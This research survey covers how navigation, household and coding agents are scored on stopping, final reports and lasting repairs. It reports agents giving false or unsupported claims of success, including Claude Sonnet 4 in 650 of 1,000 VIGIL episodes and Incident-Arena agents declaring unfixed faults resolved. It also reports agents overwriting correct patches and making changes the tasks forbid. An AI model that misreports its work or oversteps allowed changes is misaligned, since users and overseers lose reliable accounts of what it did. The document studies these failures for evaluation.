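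Oracle success can also overstate how well an agent does if it walks a lot. Li and colleagues reran four existing methods on instructions that name a destination without describing the route. A method called Map-history had the highest oracle success of all, 79.08%, but succeeded in only 35.64% of episodes. It scored 4.48 out of 100 for path efficiency, which gives less credit for a success the further the agent walked beyond the shortest route. When its model was prompted to reason step by step, its oracle success fell to 56.03% but its success rate rose to 40.07%, so oracle success ranks the two versions in the wrong order.

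The version without step-by-step reasoning rarely stopped. Li and colleagues note that this differs from its published description, so its scores may not be the best the method can achieve, but they still show how much the two measures can differ. The same effect appears within a single agent. On detailed route instructions with a 40-step budget, Li and colleagues' own agent had 58.96% oracle success with its stopping procedure and 77.42% without it, although its ability to find the way was the same.

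Tuning an agent for oracle success could make it worse. The navigation system in *C²Nav* (Zheng, Zhang and Liu, 2026) reached the goal area in 41 of 100 episodes, which counts as oracle success, and finished successfully in 31. One of its modules decides when the agent has completed one leg of the route and should begin the next. Removing that module raised oracle success to 43% but lowered success to 26%.

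Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Uni-LaViRA*, sorted the failures from 1,800 trials on six benchmarks, including route following, object search and drone flight. In 9.6% of trials the agent reached the goal but walked on, ending only 3.7 metres away on average. In 17.7% of trials the agent stopped early at a wrong target, on average 11 metres from the goal. The gap between oracle success and success was widest on the drone task, at 67.3% and 40.0%. Ding and colleagues attribute the gap to altitude, because a drone can fly over its target without seeing it clearly enough to recognise it.

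How runs that exhaust their budget are scored can change a result just as much. Dai, Wu and Zhu (2026), in *How Far Can GPT-6-Astra Go?*, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to steer a simulated robot through 50 R2R-CE episodes, without training it for navigation. A surrounding program chose what the model saw and checked its decisions. The robot entered the three-metre circle in 31 episodes (62%) and was inside it at the end of 26 (52%). Only 18 (36%) ended there with a stop that the program accepted. In the other eight, the 100-step budget ran out while the robot happened to be inside the circle. One of those runs ended 0.68 metres from the goal, and the model's last decision had been to move forward.

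The reported success rate of 52% is based on where each run ended, regardless of how it ended. If success also required an accepted stop, the rate would be 36%. That figure does not measure the model alone, because an accepted stop needed both the model's judgement and the program's approval, and Dai and colleagues ran the test only once. The three-metre limit also has some arbitrary effects, since one of the three accepted stops that fell outside it was at 3.04 metres.

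### Why agents walk past the goal

In *Stopwatch*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) traced many missed stops to perception. Their agents had to find a named object, such as a flower vase, in an unfamiliar home. A model trained to imitate expert demonstrations came within 0.25 metres of the object in 76% of episodes but succeeded in only 52%. They then gave the same model a line of text before each action that correctly listed the objects in view and the distance to the goal. Success rose to 89%, and failures after reaching the goal fell from 24% of episodes to 5%.

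That accounts for 19 of the 37 points gained. The other 18 came from runs that had previously never got so close, partly because the model no longer stopped at the wrong object. Liu and colleagues attribute the original weakness to the training data. Each expert demonstration contains many search steps but only one stop, and only for the kinds of object in the training set. The model can search for a new kind of object in the same way as for a familiar one, but it has to recognise the new object to know when to stop.

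In one of the paper's examples, LightNav-0, an existing navigation model, came within 0.25 metres of the target flower vase at step 40 and had it in view. Instead of stopping, it turned away, walked on for 240 steps and stopped 7.4 metres from the vase.

A rule that depends on where the agent stops also needs an accurate way to check whether the goal is there. In the benchmark that Liu and colleagues used, a stop counted only if the object's label matched the goal word exactly, so an agent told to find a couch failed if it stopped at one labelled "sofa". After Liu and colleagues merged such labels and dropped episodes with wrong annotations, LightNav-0's success rate on unfamiliar objects rose from 47.5% to 60.8%. An evaluator who sees a large gap between oracle success and success should therefore check some of the rejected stops by hand.

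The agents in the table below were still at the goal at the end of 45% to 86% of the episodes in which they reached it. Tests differ in how close an agent must get to count as having arrived, so the last column is more useful for seeing the range than for ranking the systems.

| Agent and test | Source | Oracle success | Success | Success as a share of oracle success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaNav, one training run | Karim and colleagues | 62.2% | 53.6% | 86% |
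| GPT-6 Astra, any ending | Dai and colleagues | 62% | 52% | 84% |
| GPT-6 Astra, accepted stop required | Dai and colleagues | 62% | 36% | 58% |
| C²Nav with a small open model | Zheng and colleagues | 41% | 31% | 76% |
| Imitation-trained object search | Liu and colleagues | 76% | 52% | 68% |
| Uni-LaViRA, drone task | Ding and colleagues | 67.3% | 40.0% | 59% |
| Map-history, destination only | Li and colleagues | 79.1% | 35.6% | 45% |

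### Scoring the final report

An agent may stop in the right place without recognising it. When the agent's budget is nearly gone, Li and colleagues' stopping procedure makes it walk back to the most promising place it has seen. On detailed route instructions, 30% of episodes ended this way. Some of them counted as successes, although the agent had never settled on a destination.

VIGIL, the household benchmark by Chen and colleagues, tests recognition more directly by requiring a report. It has 1,000 episodes in simulated homes, split equally among eight kinds of task. Four are short and test one ability each: clicking on a named object, approaching it, finding it when it is out of view, and reading its state (on or off, open or closed). The other four combine abilities, such as finding an object and then operating it, or clearing an obstacle first. Episodes have budgets of 5 to 40 steps.

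The agent sees one first-person colour image per step and receives no message about whether an action worked. Without this restriction, an agent could produce a correct report by repeating what the simulator had told it. To end the episode, it submits a report with a status such as "success", "fail", "on" or "closed" and a short justification. A program compares the status with the true state, and a run that achieves world-state completion ($W$) earns benchmark success ($B$) only if the two match. The two scores and the report together distinguish four outcomes:

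| Outcome | What happened | $W$ | $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified success | The goal holds and the report matches | 1 | 1 |
| Post-attainment drift | The goal holds, but the agent never reports | 1 | 0 |
| Unsupported commitment | The agent reports something that the state contradicts | Usually 0 | 0 |
| Missed execution | The agent does not complete the task | 0 | 0 |

When the task is only to read a state, an unsupported commitment can have a $W$ of 1, because the agent may have the microwave in plain view and still report that its closed door is open.

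$W$ measures success at end, except in the tasks where the agent has to find an object. There, $W$ stays at 1 once the object has come into view, as under success once. In the approach tasks, an agent that came close to the object and then left gets a $W$ of 0, so VIGIL does not distinguish it from one that never arrived. In the tasks that only ask for a state, an agent can add up to 12.5 points to its $W$ without changing anything. Qwen3-VL-2B, a very small model, got nearly all of its $W$ of 12.7% that way, and its $B$ was 0.

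Chen and colleagues compared 20 models. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B completed almost the same share of tasks, with a $W$ of 40.4% and 39.9%, but their $B$ scores were 37.1% and 17.4%. InternVL3.5-38B met the goal in 399 episodes and never filed a report in 201 of them. After meeting the goal, it mostly kept moving around the house. The standard version of Qwen3-VL-32B had a higher $W$ than the version that reasons at length before acting (39.2% against 30.7%) but a lower $B$ (18.9% against 26.4%).

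When models did report correctly, they did so on average within two steps of first meeting the goal. They tended either to recognise the goal almost at once or to miss it altogether.

### False reports of success

Other models reported success too readily. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, falsely reported success in 650 of the 1,000 episodes, and in 88% of those cases it had made no progress. Across the ten models that Chen and colleagues studied in detail, 65% to 88% of false success reports came when the agent had made no progress. In one episode, the agent had to walk to a refrigerator and open it. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so and then reported success, while the other models shown submitted reports that the final state contradicted, some after trying and failing to open the door.

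Such a report could mean that the model misjudged what it saw, or that it routinely reports "success" to end an episode. Either way, the person who asked is left with a closed refrigerator. Chen and colleagues point out that they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

The difference between $W$ and $B$ does not reveal this kind of failure. For Claude Sonnet 4 it was only 4.1 points, smaller than for many models that reported more carefully, because the model rarely met the goal and so had few successes to lose through a missing or wrong report. The difference is informative only when read alongside the rate of false reports.

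$B$ also gives an agent a reason to claim success when it may have failed. A false claim scores 0, the same as silence or an honest admission of failure, so an agent on its last step loses nothing by claiming success. Chen and colleagues recalculated $B$ as if every run had ended with a report of "success". InternVL3.5-38B's score rose from 17.4% to 29.1% without any improvement in its behaviour or judgement. Most models' scores fell, largely because "success" is always the wrong answer when the task is to report whether something is on or open.

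An evaluator can remove the incentive by charging for false claims. Suppose a verified success earns 1 point, a false claim costs $\lambda$ points, and silence or an admission of failure earns 0. An agent that believes the goal is met with probability $p$ can expect

$$p - \lambda(1 - p)$$

from claiming success. This is positive only if $p > \lambda/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0$, as in $B$, a claim is worthwhile at any probability above zero. With $\lambda = 1$ the agent should claim success only if it is more than 50% sure, and with $\lambda = 3$ only if it is more than 75% sure. The right value depends on how much harm a false report would do.

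### Does better movement fix the reports?

An agent might fail to report because it wasted its steps walking into furniture. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding two signals after each action, one for an object out of reach and one for a blocked path. Neither signal showed whether the task was complete.

| Model | Change in $W$ (points) | Change in $B$ (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +13.9 | +13.0 |
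| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | +12.1 | +12.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | +8.0 | +12.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | +4.5 | +2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | −0.6 | +1.5 |

For some models, wasted steps were clearly part of the problem. Qwen3.6-27B gained more in $B$ than in $W$, and the share of its episodes that ended without a report fell by 17.6 points. InternVL3.5-38B ran into obstacles less often, 7.4 times per episode instead of 11.9, but was no more likely to file a report. Claude Sonnet 4 took 10.8 steps on average instead of 6.8. Its false reports fell by 23 points, but almost none of them were replaced by verified successes.

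These results make it unlikely that poor movement explains all of the missing and false reports. The reporting format may explain some of them, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge that requiring a report may cause failures that would not appear if the agent only had to stop. For example, RoboBrain2.5-4B, a model trained for robots, had the object in view at the end of 94.4% of the state-reading tasks but scored 0 on all of them, because it only ever reported "success" or "fail" and never "on", "off", "open" or "closed". The model failed to follow the format, but its perception may have been fine.

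The wording of the instructions mattered less. Chen and colleagues removed two sentences that warned against claiming success on appearances alone and reran 20 openly available model configurations. $W$ changed by at most 3.5 points and $B$ by at most 4.8 in any configuration. They did not test a version in which the agent only has to stop.

### Whether stopping should count towards capability

Some researchers leave stopping out of the score. *EmbodiExp* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can reuse experience from earlier tasks, and measured success with $W$ on two of VIGIL's task types. Four of its five authors had also worked on VIGIL, so they knew what $W$ omits. This choice is defensible for their question, because a change in agents' reporting habits could otherwise hide a change in their ability to reuse experience, or be mistaken for one.

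Evidence also suggests that developers can repair stopping separately from the rest of the system. Liu and colleagues added a second model that describes the objects in view and estimates the distance to the goal. Li and colleagues kept the same small model and added a rule that lets it stop only if the current place looks about as promising as the best place so far. Removing that rule lowered success by 9.3 points. If a small addition can supply the missing skill, a single combined score could lead a developer to retrain the part of the system that already works. Such a score would make InternVL3.5-38B look half as capable as Doubao-Seed-1.8 at household tasks that the two completed equally often.

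But the person using the agent needs it both to reach the goal and to stop there, and until someone fixes the stopping, it can only do the first. A robot sent to the kitchen may reach it and keep walking. In a benchmark the step budget eventually halts it, but in a home it may continue until its battery runs down or somebody intervenes. Agents that operate phones have the same weakness. In tests by Wu and colleagues, some clicked on switches that were already in the right position. Coding agents sometimes keep working after solving a task and damage their own solution, and an agent that declares a repair complete too early may leave its user with a fault that nobody is looking for.

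The user's argument is stronger for an agent that will work unattended, so the main score should require a correct stop. If the user also relies on the agent's closing message, the score should require a correct report too. $W$ is a fair main score when a person watches the agent and ends the run, because that person judges when to stop. Oracle success is a poor main score in either case because it rises with the distance an agent walks and falls when an agent stops too early. An evaluator who wants to measure navigation separately from stopping can follow Karim and colleagues and repeat the test with a perfect stop. This needs a second set of runs because the original recordings end wherever the agent chose to stop.

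## Re-scoring coding runs step by step to find lost solutions

SWE-bench scores only the patch that an agent submits, so a failed run looks the same whether the agent never found a fix or found one and then broke it. An evaluator can separate the two cases by saving the patch after every step and testing each version after the run. The evaluator can then count how many runs produced a working patch at any step and how many ended with one, and use the two counts to calculate the rate of lost success.

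*Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a lost solution to a bug in Django, a Python framework for building websites. Django attached a length check to text fields even when they had no maximum length. At turn 34, an agent built on the model Qwen3-32B added the missing condition, which made its code identical to the reference fix. Fourteen steps later, it tried to make the same change again by replacing a larger block of code, and deleted a neighbouring line that text fields need. The patch it submitted contained only a script for reproducing the bug. Kim and colleagues ran the benchmark's tests on the version from turn 34, and it passed all of them.

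### Recording and scoring every version

The agent never sees the tests that decide its score, so researchers call them *hidden tests*. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, scored every version of the agent's code with them. The procedure has four steps:

1. After each step of the run, save the patch, meaning the difference between the current code and the code the agent started with.
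2. When the run is over, remove duplicates. Many steps only read files or run tests, so consecutive patches are often identical.
3. Apply each remaining version to a clean copy of the project and run the hidden tests.
4. Mark the first version that passes and the last version that passes.

If an earlier version passes and the final one fails, the agent lost its solution, and the edit right after the last passing version broke it.

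The agent must not learn any of these results, because it would then know when to stop. Cim and colleagues saved each patch while the agent was waiting for the model's next response, and ran the tests only after the run. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, tested the code after every action during the run, but also hid the results from the agent. They counted a task as complete at the first passing version, so that a later destructive edit could not change the recorded time. Their solve rates, such as 29 of 35 attempts for GPT-5.6 Luna, therefore measure how often the code passed the tests at least once during an attempt, and are not comparable with ordinary SWE-bench scores.

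An evaluator who has only a record of the agent's commands can run them again in a fresh copy of the project, but this may not reproduce the original run. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, compared files and printed output after every step and reproduced only 70 of 94 runs exactly, because some commands print different values each time. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, studied about 6,000 runs by eight open models and checked only whether the final patch matched the recorded one, which it did in 4,009 of 4,012 runs. A matching final patch does not prove that every earlier version matched too. Saving patches during the run avoids this problem.

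The command that extracts the patch can also introduce errors. Yang and colleagues first used a comparison that left out *staged* changes, which are edits the agent has marked to include in its next saved version of the project. If an agent had staged all its edits, its patch came out empty and counted as a failure. This lowered the measured solve rate of some models by up to 7 points. Gemma-4-31B's rate, for example, rose from 35.8% to 42.8% after the correction.

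The same error can make a solution look lost when it wasn't. An agent that fixes a bug and then stages the fix appears to go from a correct patch to no patch. Yang and colleagues had tried to recover lost solutions by submitting the last version that passed the agent's own tests, if the agent had changed the code since then. On 386 runs, this seemed to raise the solve rate by 1.3 points, but the gain was only 0.3 points after the correction. Official scoring had not revealed the error because the official scorer received the same incomplete patches. Comparing the code with the starting version, as in step 1, avoids the error because the comparison includes staged edits.

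### How many solutions agents lose

Cim and colleagues ran five models on SWE-bench Verified (500 Python tasks), SWE-bench Multilingual (300 tasks in nine programming languages), and the harder SWE-bench Pro. Depending on the model and dataset, 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct patch ended without one.

Those percentages leave out runs that never reached a correct patch, so they are not yet rates of lost success. If $f$ is the share of runs that lost a correct patch among those that had one, then

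$$\overline{S_{\text{end}}} = \overline{S_{\text{once}}} \times (1 - f)$$

Laguna-XS.2, an open model, solved 48.0% of the Multilingual tasks and lost 8% of the solutions it had reached. Its success once is 48.0% / 0.92, or about 52.2%, and its lost success is about 4.2 percentage points, or 12 or 13 of the 300 tasks. The table applies the same conversion to the four settings that Cim and colleagues studied most closely. The two middle columns are shares of the runs that reached a correct patch, and the last two are approximate because the published loss rates are whole percentages.

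| Model and dataset | Success at end | Broke a correct patch, then repaired it | Broke it and ended unsolved | Success once | Lost success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, Verified | 43.8% | 3% | 1% | 44.2% | 0.4 points |
| Qwen3-Coder, Multilingual | 22.3% | 10% | 8% | 24.2% | 1.9 points |
| Laguna-XS.2, Verified | 56.0% | 11% | 5% | 58.9% | 2.9 points |
| Laguna-XS.2, Multilingual | 48.0% | 31% | 8% | 52.2% | 4.2 points |

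Coding agents lose a success far less often than navigation agents do. In these settings, 92% to 99% of the coding runs that reached a correct patch still had one at the end, while 45% to 86% of the navigation episodes that reached the goal ended there. This is probably because reading files and running tests doesn't change a patch, whereas a robot that keeps walking leaves its destination.

Lost success doesn't count damage that the agent later repairs, and such damage can be common. On Multilingual, Laguna-XS.2 broke a correct patch in 39% of the runs that had one, then repaired it in four out of five of those cases. A smaller step budget could have ended some of these runs before the repair.

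Kim and colleagues examined 914 runs on SWE-bench Verified in which the agent had edited the right functions but submitted a wrong patch. The runs came from seven models working through SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model read, edit and run code. In 97 of the runs, the agent had at some point written code close to the reference fix and then overwritten or spoiled it. In five of those 97, the agent had reproduced the reference fix exactly, and all five versions passed the hidden tests.

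Only those five are confirmed lost solutions. Another 25 came very close to the reference fix, but Kim and colleagues could not test them reliably because their method of reconstructing the patches introduced errors. Comparing text with a reference can also miss a correct fix written differently. Testing every version avoids both problems.

The 97 cases show that short runs are at risk too. Kim and colleagues sorted the 914 runs into four groups by length, and the agent spoiled a nearly correct fix in about 10% to 11% of the runs in each group. But repeated editing that never settled on a solution rose from 10.5% of the shortest runs to 52.9% of the longest. The agents that kept editing may have run longer because they were stuck.

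All of these counts use the hidden tests to decide which patches are correct, but the tests pass some wrong patches and reject some correct ones. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), an auditor wrote new tests for patches that had passed every test in SWE-bench Verified and showed that 26.8% of the patches were wrong. OpenAI audited a subset of the benchmark's problems that models often failed, and its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected working solutions. The "first correct patch" is therefore only the first patch to pass the tests, and an agent that later fixes a fault the tests don't cover gets no credit for it. A solution counted as "lost" may also have been replaced by a sound rewrite that the tests wrongly reject.

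### What agents do after the fix

Cim and colleagues call the number of steps between the first correct patch and the end of the run *termination lag*. Laguna-XS.2 on Verified typically had a correct patch by step 38 and stopped at step 95. Across the four settings in the table, a median of 35% to 60% of a solved run came after the first correct patch. The medians for two commercial models on Verified were similar, at 54% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 36% for GPT-6 Luna.

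Agents spent 48% to 63% of these extra steps checking their work, such as by running or writing tests, and another 15% to 29% reading code. Edits to the project's source code made up only 2% to 6% of the steps for most models. The exception was Seed-OSS on SWE-bench Pro, at 19%, but it solved few tasks, so that figure rests on a small sample. Most of the extra work therefore just takes time and money, while the few source code edits could break the solution.

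Some checking is reasonable when an agent cannot see the hidden tests. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) removed that reason by giving agents all the tests for 100 programming problems and telling them that no other tests mattered. In Python, Google's Gemma typically produced 1,820 tokens (small units of text) before its first correct solution and another 3,628 afterwards. GLM, another open model, produced 758 before and 117 after.

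The difference came partly from whether the agents used the tests. Gemma and a Qwen model had usually not run any test before they rewrote a solution that was already correct. In one run, Gemma passed every test, decided that its code might be too slow and tried to optimise it, producing a version that failed them all. It fixed that version, broke it again and submitted the broken code. GLM ran the tests it had and used them to decide when to stop.

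### Why an agent cannot stop at its first correct patch

Cim and colleagues also calculated what would happen if every run ended at its first correct patch. The median solved run in the four settings would be 35% to 60% shorter, and no agent would lose a solution. No agent could follow this rule, because it depends on the hidden test results. The results are therefore a *hindsight bound*, a limit on what any real stopping rule could achieve.

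The agent has to rely on its own evidence, which is weaker. In the runs that Yang and colleagues studied, when the agent's own tests had passed, the code still failed the hidden tests about 30% of the time. Choosing the right tests helped only a little. Even when their main model, Qwen3.6-27B, ran the file or module where the benchmark puts its hidden tests, 28% of the patches were wrong.

Continuing to edit can therefore repair a patch as well as break it. In the settings where Cim and colleagues examined first edits, the agent's first edit was already correct in 38% to 82% of the runs that ever reached a correct patch. Stopping there would have lost the other 18% to 62%. Yang and colleagues found that when Qwen3.6-27B in SWE-agent continued after its own tests first passed, 24 failing patches had become correct by the end of the run and 3 correct ones had broken.

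Agents are also bad at judging when they have finished. Yang and colleagues interrupted Qwen3.6-27B the first time its tests passed and asked whether it would submit. It said yes in only 6% to 7% of 439 cases, although 61% to 72% of the patches it declined to submit were already correct. A second copy of the model, which saw only the problem, the patch and the test output, asked for more work on 160 of 272 correct patches.

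Kim and colleagues suggest saving any version that passes the tests and protecting it from later edits. This would have recovered all five of their confirmed lost solutions. But they found those versions by comparing them with the reference fix and confirmed them with the hidden tests, and an agent has neither while it is working. In practice, it would have to use the project's existing tests, which can accept a wrong patch. Testing after every edit could also multiply the number of test runs by 10 to 40.

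### Judging a stopping rule from recorded runs

A usable stopping rule has to depend on what the agent can observe. Yang and colleagues tested two such rules. *First pass* submits the patch as soon as the agent runs the project's tests and they pass. *Twice passed* waits until the tests have passed twice with no change to the patch in between.

The evaluator can try these rules on runs that have already finished. If the "twice passed" rule would have stopped a run at step 40, the evaluator looks up the hidden test result for the patch at step 40 and compares it with the result for the final patch. This is valid because the rule does nothing before step 40, so the agent would have received the same inputs and taken the same actions up to then.

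That argument requires three things:

- The rule uses only information that was available to the agent at that step.
- It does nothing except end the run or choose among versions the agent has already written.
- The record preserves the patches, test outputs and costs that the rule and the evaluator need.

A rule that looks at the hidden tests breaks the first condition, although it can still serve as a hindsight bound. Changing the prompt, asking the agent a question or retraining it breaks the second, because the agent might then act differently, so those changes need new runs. Shen and colleagues, for instance, had to resume an agent repeatedly from each point in a failed run to estimate how likely it was to succeed from there. This took 15,576 continuations for 47 runs.

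The effect of restarting an agent also can't be determined from the interrupted run alone, because it depends on how often a fresh attempt succeeds within the remaining budget. Jain and Vedam give an example in which half of all runs would succeed if left alone, and a monitor flags 90% of the failing runs and 10% of the successful ones. Restarting the flagged runs lowers the solve rate by 5 points if fresh attempts never succeed, but raises it by 35 points if they succeed 80% of the time. Other recorded attempts at the same task can be used to estimate this success rate, but five attempts per task and model were too few to settle any of the 103 comparisons that Jain and Vedam made.

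Testing a rule that only stops a run takes far fewer tasks with recorded runs than with new ones. Most runs end the same way with or without the rule, so comparing each run with itself removes most of the random variation. Yang and colleagues estimated that detecting a 2-point change in solve rate would take 56 tasks with recorded runs and 1,184 with separate new runs for each condition. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, which is enough for the first method but not the second.

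### How well the rules worked

On 386 new runs of Qwen3.6-27B, the "twice passed" rule reduced the cost of running the model by 22.8% and lowered the solve rate by 1.0 point. Yang and colleagues had decided beforehand to say the rule preserved quality only if the 95% confidence interval excluded a loss of more than 2 points. The interval did not exclude such a loss, so although the rule reliably saved money, its effect on quality remains uncertain. Before they corrected the error involving staged changes, the estimated loss was zero and the rule passed this test.

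These runs used mini-SWE-agent, a simpler program than SWE-agent for connecting the model to the code. First pass saved more there, between 24% and 31% depending on the set of tasks, but lowered the solve rate by 3.9 points on one set. A fixed limit on the number of steps is cruder still, because it applies whether or not the code works. In *EET* (2026), such a limit cut costs by 41.4% on average but reduced the solve rate by 10.7%. A method that decided when to stop based on experience from earlier runs cut costs by 31.8% with almost no loss in solve rate.

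For Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent, a stopping rule with perfect hindsight could save up to 25% of the cost without losing any solutions if it could act only when the agent's tests passed. If it could act at any step, it could save up to 75%, with 39 points coming from stopping successful runs as soon as the patch is correct and 36 from immediately giving up on runs that never succeed. *StopLoss* (2026) aims for the second saving by training a monitor to end runs that it predicts will fail. Such a monitor can prevent lost solutions only by accident, and it creates a new failure whenever it stops a run that would have succeeded.

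### When early stopping costs solutions

The same rule can be nearly harmless for one agent and costly for another. Twice passed lowered the solve rate of Qwen3.6-27B by 0.3 points over all its mini-SWE-agent runs, but by 2.8 points in SWE-agent. Yang and colleagues explain the difference with an identity:

$$\Delta Q = -\,r \times u \times \delta$$

$\Delta Q$ is the change in solve rate caused by the rule. The firing rate $r$ is the share of runs the rule would stop. Of those runs, $u$ is the share in which the agent would have changed its patch afterwards. The last factor, $\delta$, is the net repair per change, which is the share of those changed patches that go from wrong to correct minus the share that go from correct to wrong.

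The identity holds because stopping doesn't change the score of any other run. If the rule never fires, the run continues as usual. If it fires but the agent would have submitted the same patch, the result is the same and the run costs less.

In SWE-agent, $r$ was 0.88, $u$ was 0.40 and $\delta$ was 0.08. Out of 1,000 runs, the rule would stop 880. In 352 of these the agent would have changed its patch later, and those changes would have produced about 28 more correct patches than they broke. Stopping gives up those 28 solutions:

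$$\Delta Q = -\,0.88 \times 0.40 \times 0.08 \approx -0.028$$

The value of each later change was almost the same in mini-SWE-agent, with $\delta$ at 0.07, but the agent changed its patch in only 10% of the stopped runs. SWE-agent led the model to make many more of these changes. If the model had made them as rarely as in mini-SWE-agent, SWE-agent's loss would have been about 0.7 points instead of 2.8.

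For some agents, stopping early improves the result. DeepSeek-V4-Flash broke more patches than it repaired after its tests had passed twice, so its $\delta$ was −0.18. Stopping it at that point with the Twice passed rule raised its solve rate by 0.9 points and saved 13.5% of the cost. Qwen3-Coder and the Gemma models rarely had a passing run of the project's tests, so the rule almost never fired and had almost no effect.

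Lost success is the special case of the same identity in which a rule stops every run at its first correct patch. Later changes could only keep the patch correct or break it, so $\delta$ would be zero or negative, and the solve rate would rise by exactly $\overline{S_{\text{once}}} - \overline{S_{\text{end}}}$. The table gives this difference as 4.2 points for Laguna-XS.2 on Multilingual.

An evaluator can measure $r$ and $u$ on ordinary runs without hidden tests. Because $\delta$ cannot exceed 1, the loss from the rule cannot exceed $r \times u$. That product was roughly 4% in mini-SWE-agent, so the loss would have been limited even in the worst case. In SWE-agent it was 35%, which is far too high to accept the rule without measuring $\delta$. Using a $\delta$ measured on other agents is risky, since DeepSeek's had the opposite sign.

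### Training an agent to stop

Developers can train the agent to follow a rule instead of applying it from outside. Yang and colleagues cut recorded runs of Qwen3.6-27B at the point where the tests had passed twice on the same patch, and trained the model on 215 such examples to submit at that point. They also trained it on 896 examples from earlier points in the runs to carry on as it normally would. They did not use the hidden tests to choose the stopping points.

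Training changes how the agent behaves throughout a run, so recorded runs could not show its full effect. Yang and colleagues therefore ran the trained agents on 256 tasks held out from training, and repeated the training six times with different random settings. On average, the agents cost 30.0% less to run and their solve rate fell by 1.2 percentage points, with changes across the six repetitions ranging from −3.1 to +1.2 points. As with the rule itself, the saving was consistent, but the results did not rule out a loss of more than 2 points.

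Control experiments showed that the stopping examples had to come at the right moments. Training on the same runs without any stopping examples saved nothing. When Yang and colleagues placed the stopping examples at random earlier steps, the agent learned to give up and solved only 2.2% of the tasks.

The trained agent also picked up the rule's weaknesses. In SWE-agent, where the twice passed rule loses many later repairs, the trained agent cost 56.9% less, but its solve rate was 3.2 points lower. Yang and colleagues then tried to teach it a better rule. They used the hidden tests to mark the first point where the agent's own tests had passed and the patch was correct. That agent did worse, losing 4.5 points. Its training examples depended on results it could not see while working, so it learned to stop early without learning which patches were correct.

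## Testing whether the result lasts after the agent stops

Unlike a code patch, a running service can pass every test when the agent stops and fail a minute later, because the fault is still there, traffic has built up again, or a restart has wiped out the repaired setting. Scoring by success at end can therefore count a repair that doesn't last.

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) deliberately tests an extreme case in which an agent must repair a database fault while a process it cannot reach reintroduces the fault about once a second. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had resolved the fault. Each time, it had made a test write to the database that happened to succeed before the fault returned, and a goal check at that moment would also have passed. When nothing reintroduced the fault, the agent repaired it and reported correctly in all 17 runs.

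Ordinary repairs can also be temporary. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes network repairs in which the agent changes a machine's live settings without saving them. The connection works until the machine restarts and loads the old configuration.

Both benchmarks test *site reliability engineering* (SRE), the work of keeping online services running and repairing them when they fail. SRE benchmarks have done the most to check what happens after the agent stops.

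### Four tests for a lasting repair

The evaluator ends the agent's process, keeps realistic traffic flowing and measures the service for a fixed period. The agent has to be stopped because it can make a crashing service look healthy by restarting it every few seconds. The traffic is needed because some faults appear only under load. For example, a service with too few database connections may answer a single test request correctly but fail when a thousand users arrive.

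**Restarting the component** tests whether the agent's changes were saved. On restart, software loads its saved configuration and loses any changes made only in memory. This test should come after the wait, because a restart can also hide a fault. For example, a service that is slowly running out of memory will look healthy for a while after a restart.

An evaluator can repeat the event that triggered the incident, such as a surge of traffic or a scheduled maintenance job, to check whether the agent fixed the underlying cause or only cleared up the effects. Gao and colleagues plan to add such tasks to InfraBench. In their example, a growing workload uses up the network addresses available to new parts of an application. An agent could get a few of those parts running again, but the repair would fail when the evaluator replayed the growth.

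Restarting a service doesn't show that a repair will last. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulates *metastable failures*, in which a brief disturbance starts an overload that sustains itself. In one case, a hotel booking service times out each request after 50 milliseconds and retries it up to 30 times. At 3,000 requests per second, a short spell of processor stress causes requests to time out, and the retries keep the service overloaded after the stress has ended. Restarting the service would clear the retries and restore normal operation, but if the agent left the timeout and retry settings unchanged, the next spell of stress could start the overload again.

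**The evaluator should check that nothing is left to clean up.** A fault may leave duplicate records or a backlog of unprocessed jobs, and the agent may leave temporary settings or scripts of its own. Most of these checks belong at the end, since a backlog may clear by itself during the wait, but the evaluator should look for background scripts before the restart, which might stop them and remove the evidence.

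### Repairs that passed at first and failed later

Incident-Arena has 20 tasks, each with faults in a live application, which is an online shop, a business management system or a chat service resembling Slack. The applications run on Kubernetes, software that starts, stops and connects the parts of a large application. Fu and colleagues tested ten models at several levels of reasoning effort, with three trials per task at each level, or 3,000 trials in total. In each trial, the agent had an hour to find and repair the faults and declare the work complete.

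The evaluator then stopped the agent and measured the service for 180 seconds under fresh traffic, starting at the beginning of the next traffic cycle. To pass, a trial had to clear two gates:

- The *outcome gate* checks the share of requests served successfully, the response time and the error rate. The limits come from measurements of the healthy application before any trials.
- The *safety gate* restarts the affected service or fires the fault's trigger again, and checks that the repaired setting is still in place. It also checks that the agent changed only what the task allowed and left protected data intact.

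Fu and colleagues confirmed that a scripted reference fix passed every task and an agent that did nothing failed every task. An agent therefore can't get a high score by doing nothing, as it can on the airline tasks in τ-bench. Averaged over reasoning levels, GPT-6 Astra passed 59.0% of its trials and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54.0%. The other eight models passed between 25.6% and 44.0%.

Of all 3,000 trials, 2,129 (71.0%) passed the outcome gate, but 990 of those failed the safety gate, leaving 1,139 (38.0%) that passed both. In some of the 990, the agent had made a forbidden change, so the drop of 33 percentage points doesn't measure only durability.

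The failure analysis found that in 782 of 1,948 failures, the agent's change was in place when it declared the work complete but did not survive a restart or the next trigger. In 756, the agent declared the work complete while the service was still outside its healthy limits. A trial can belong to both groups. Success at end has no durability test, and for that reason would have passed at most 782 of the failures. The number could be lower because some of those trials had other faults when the agent declared the work complete.

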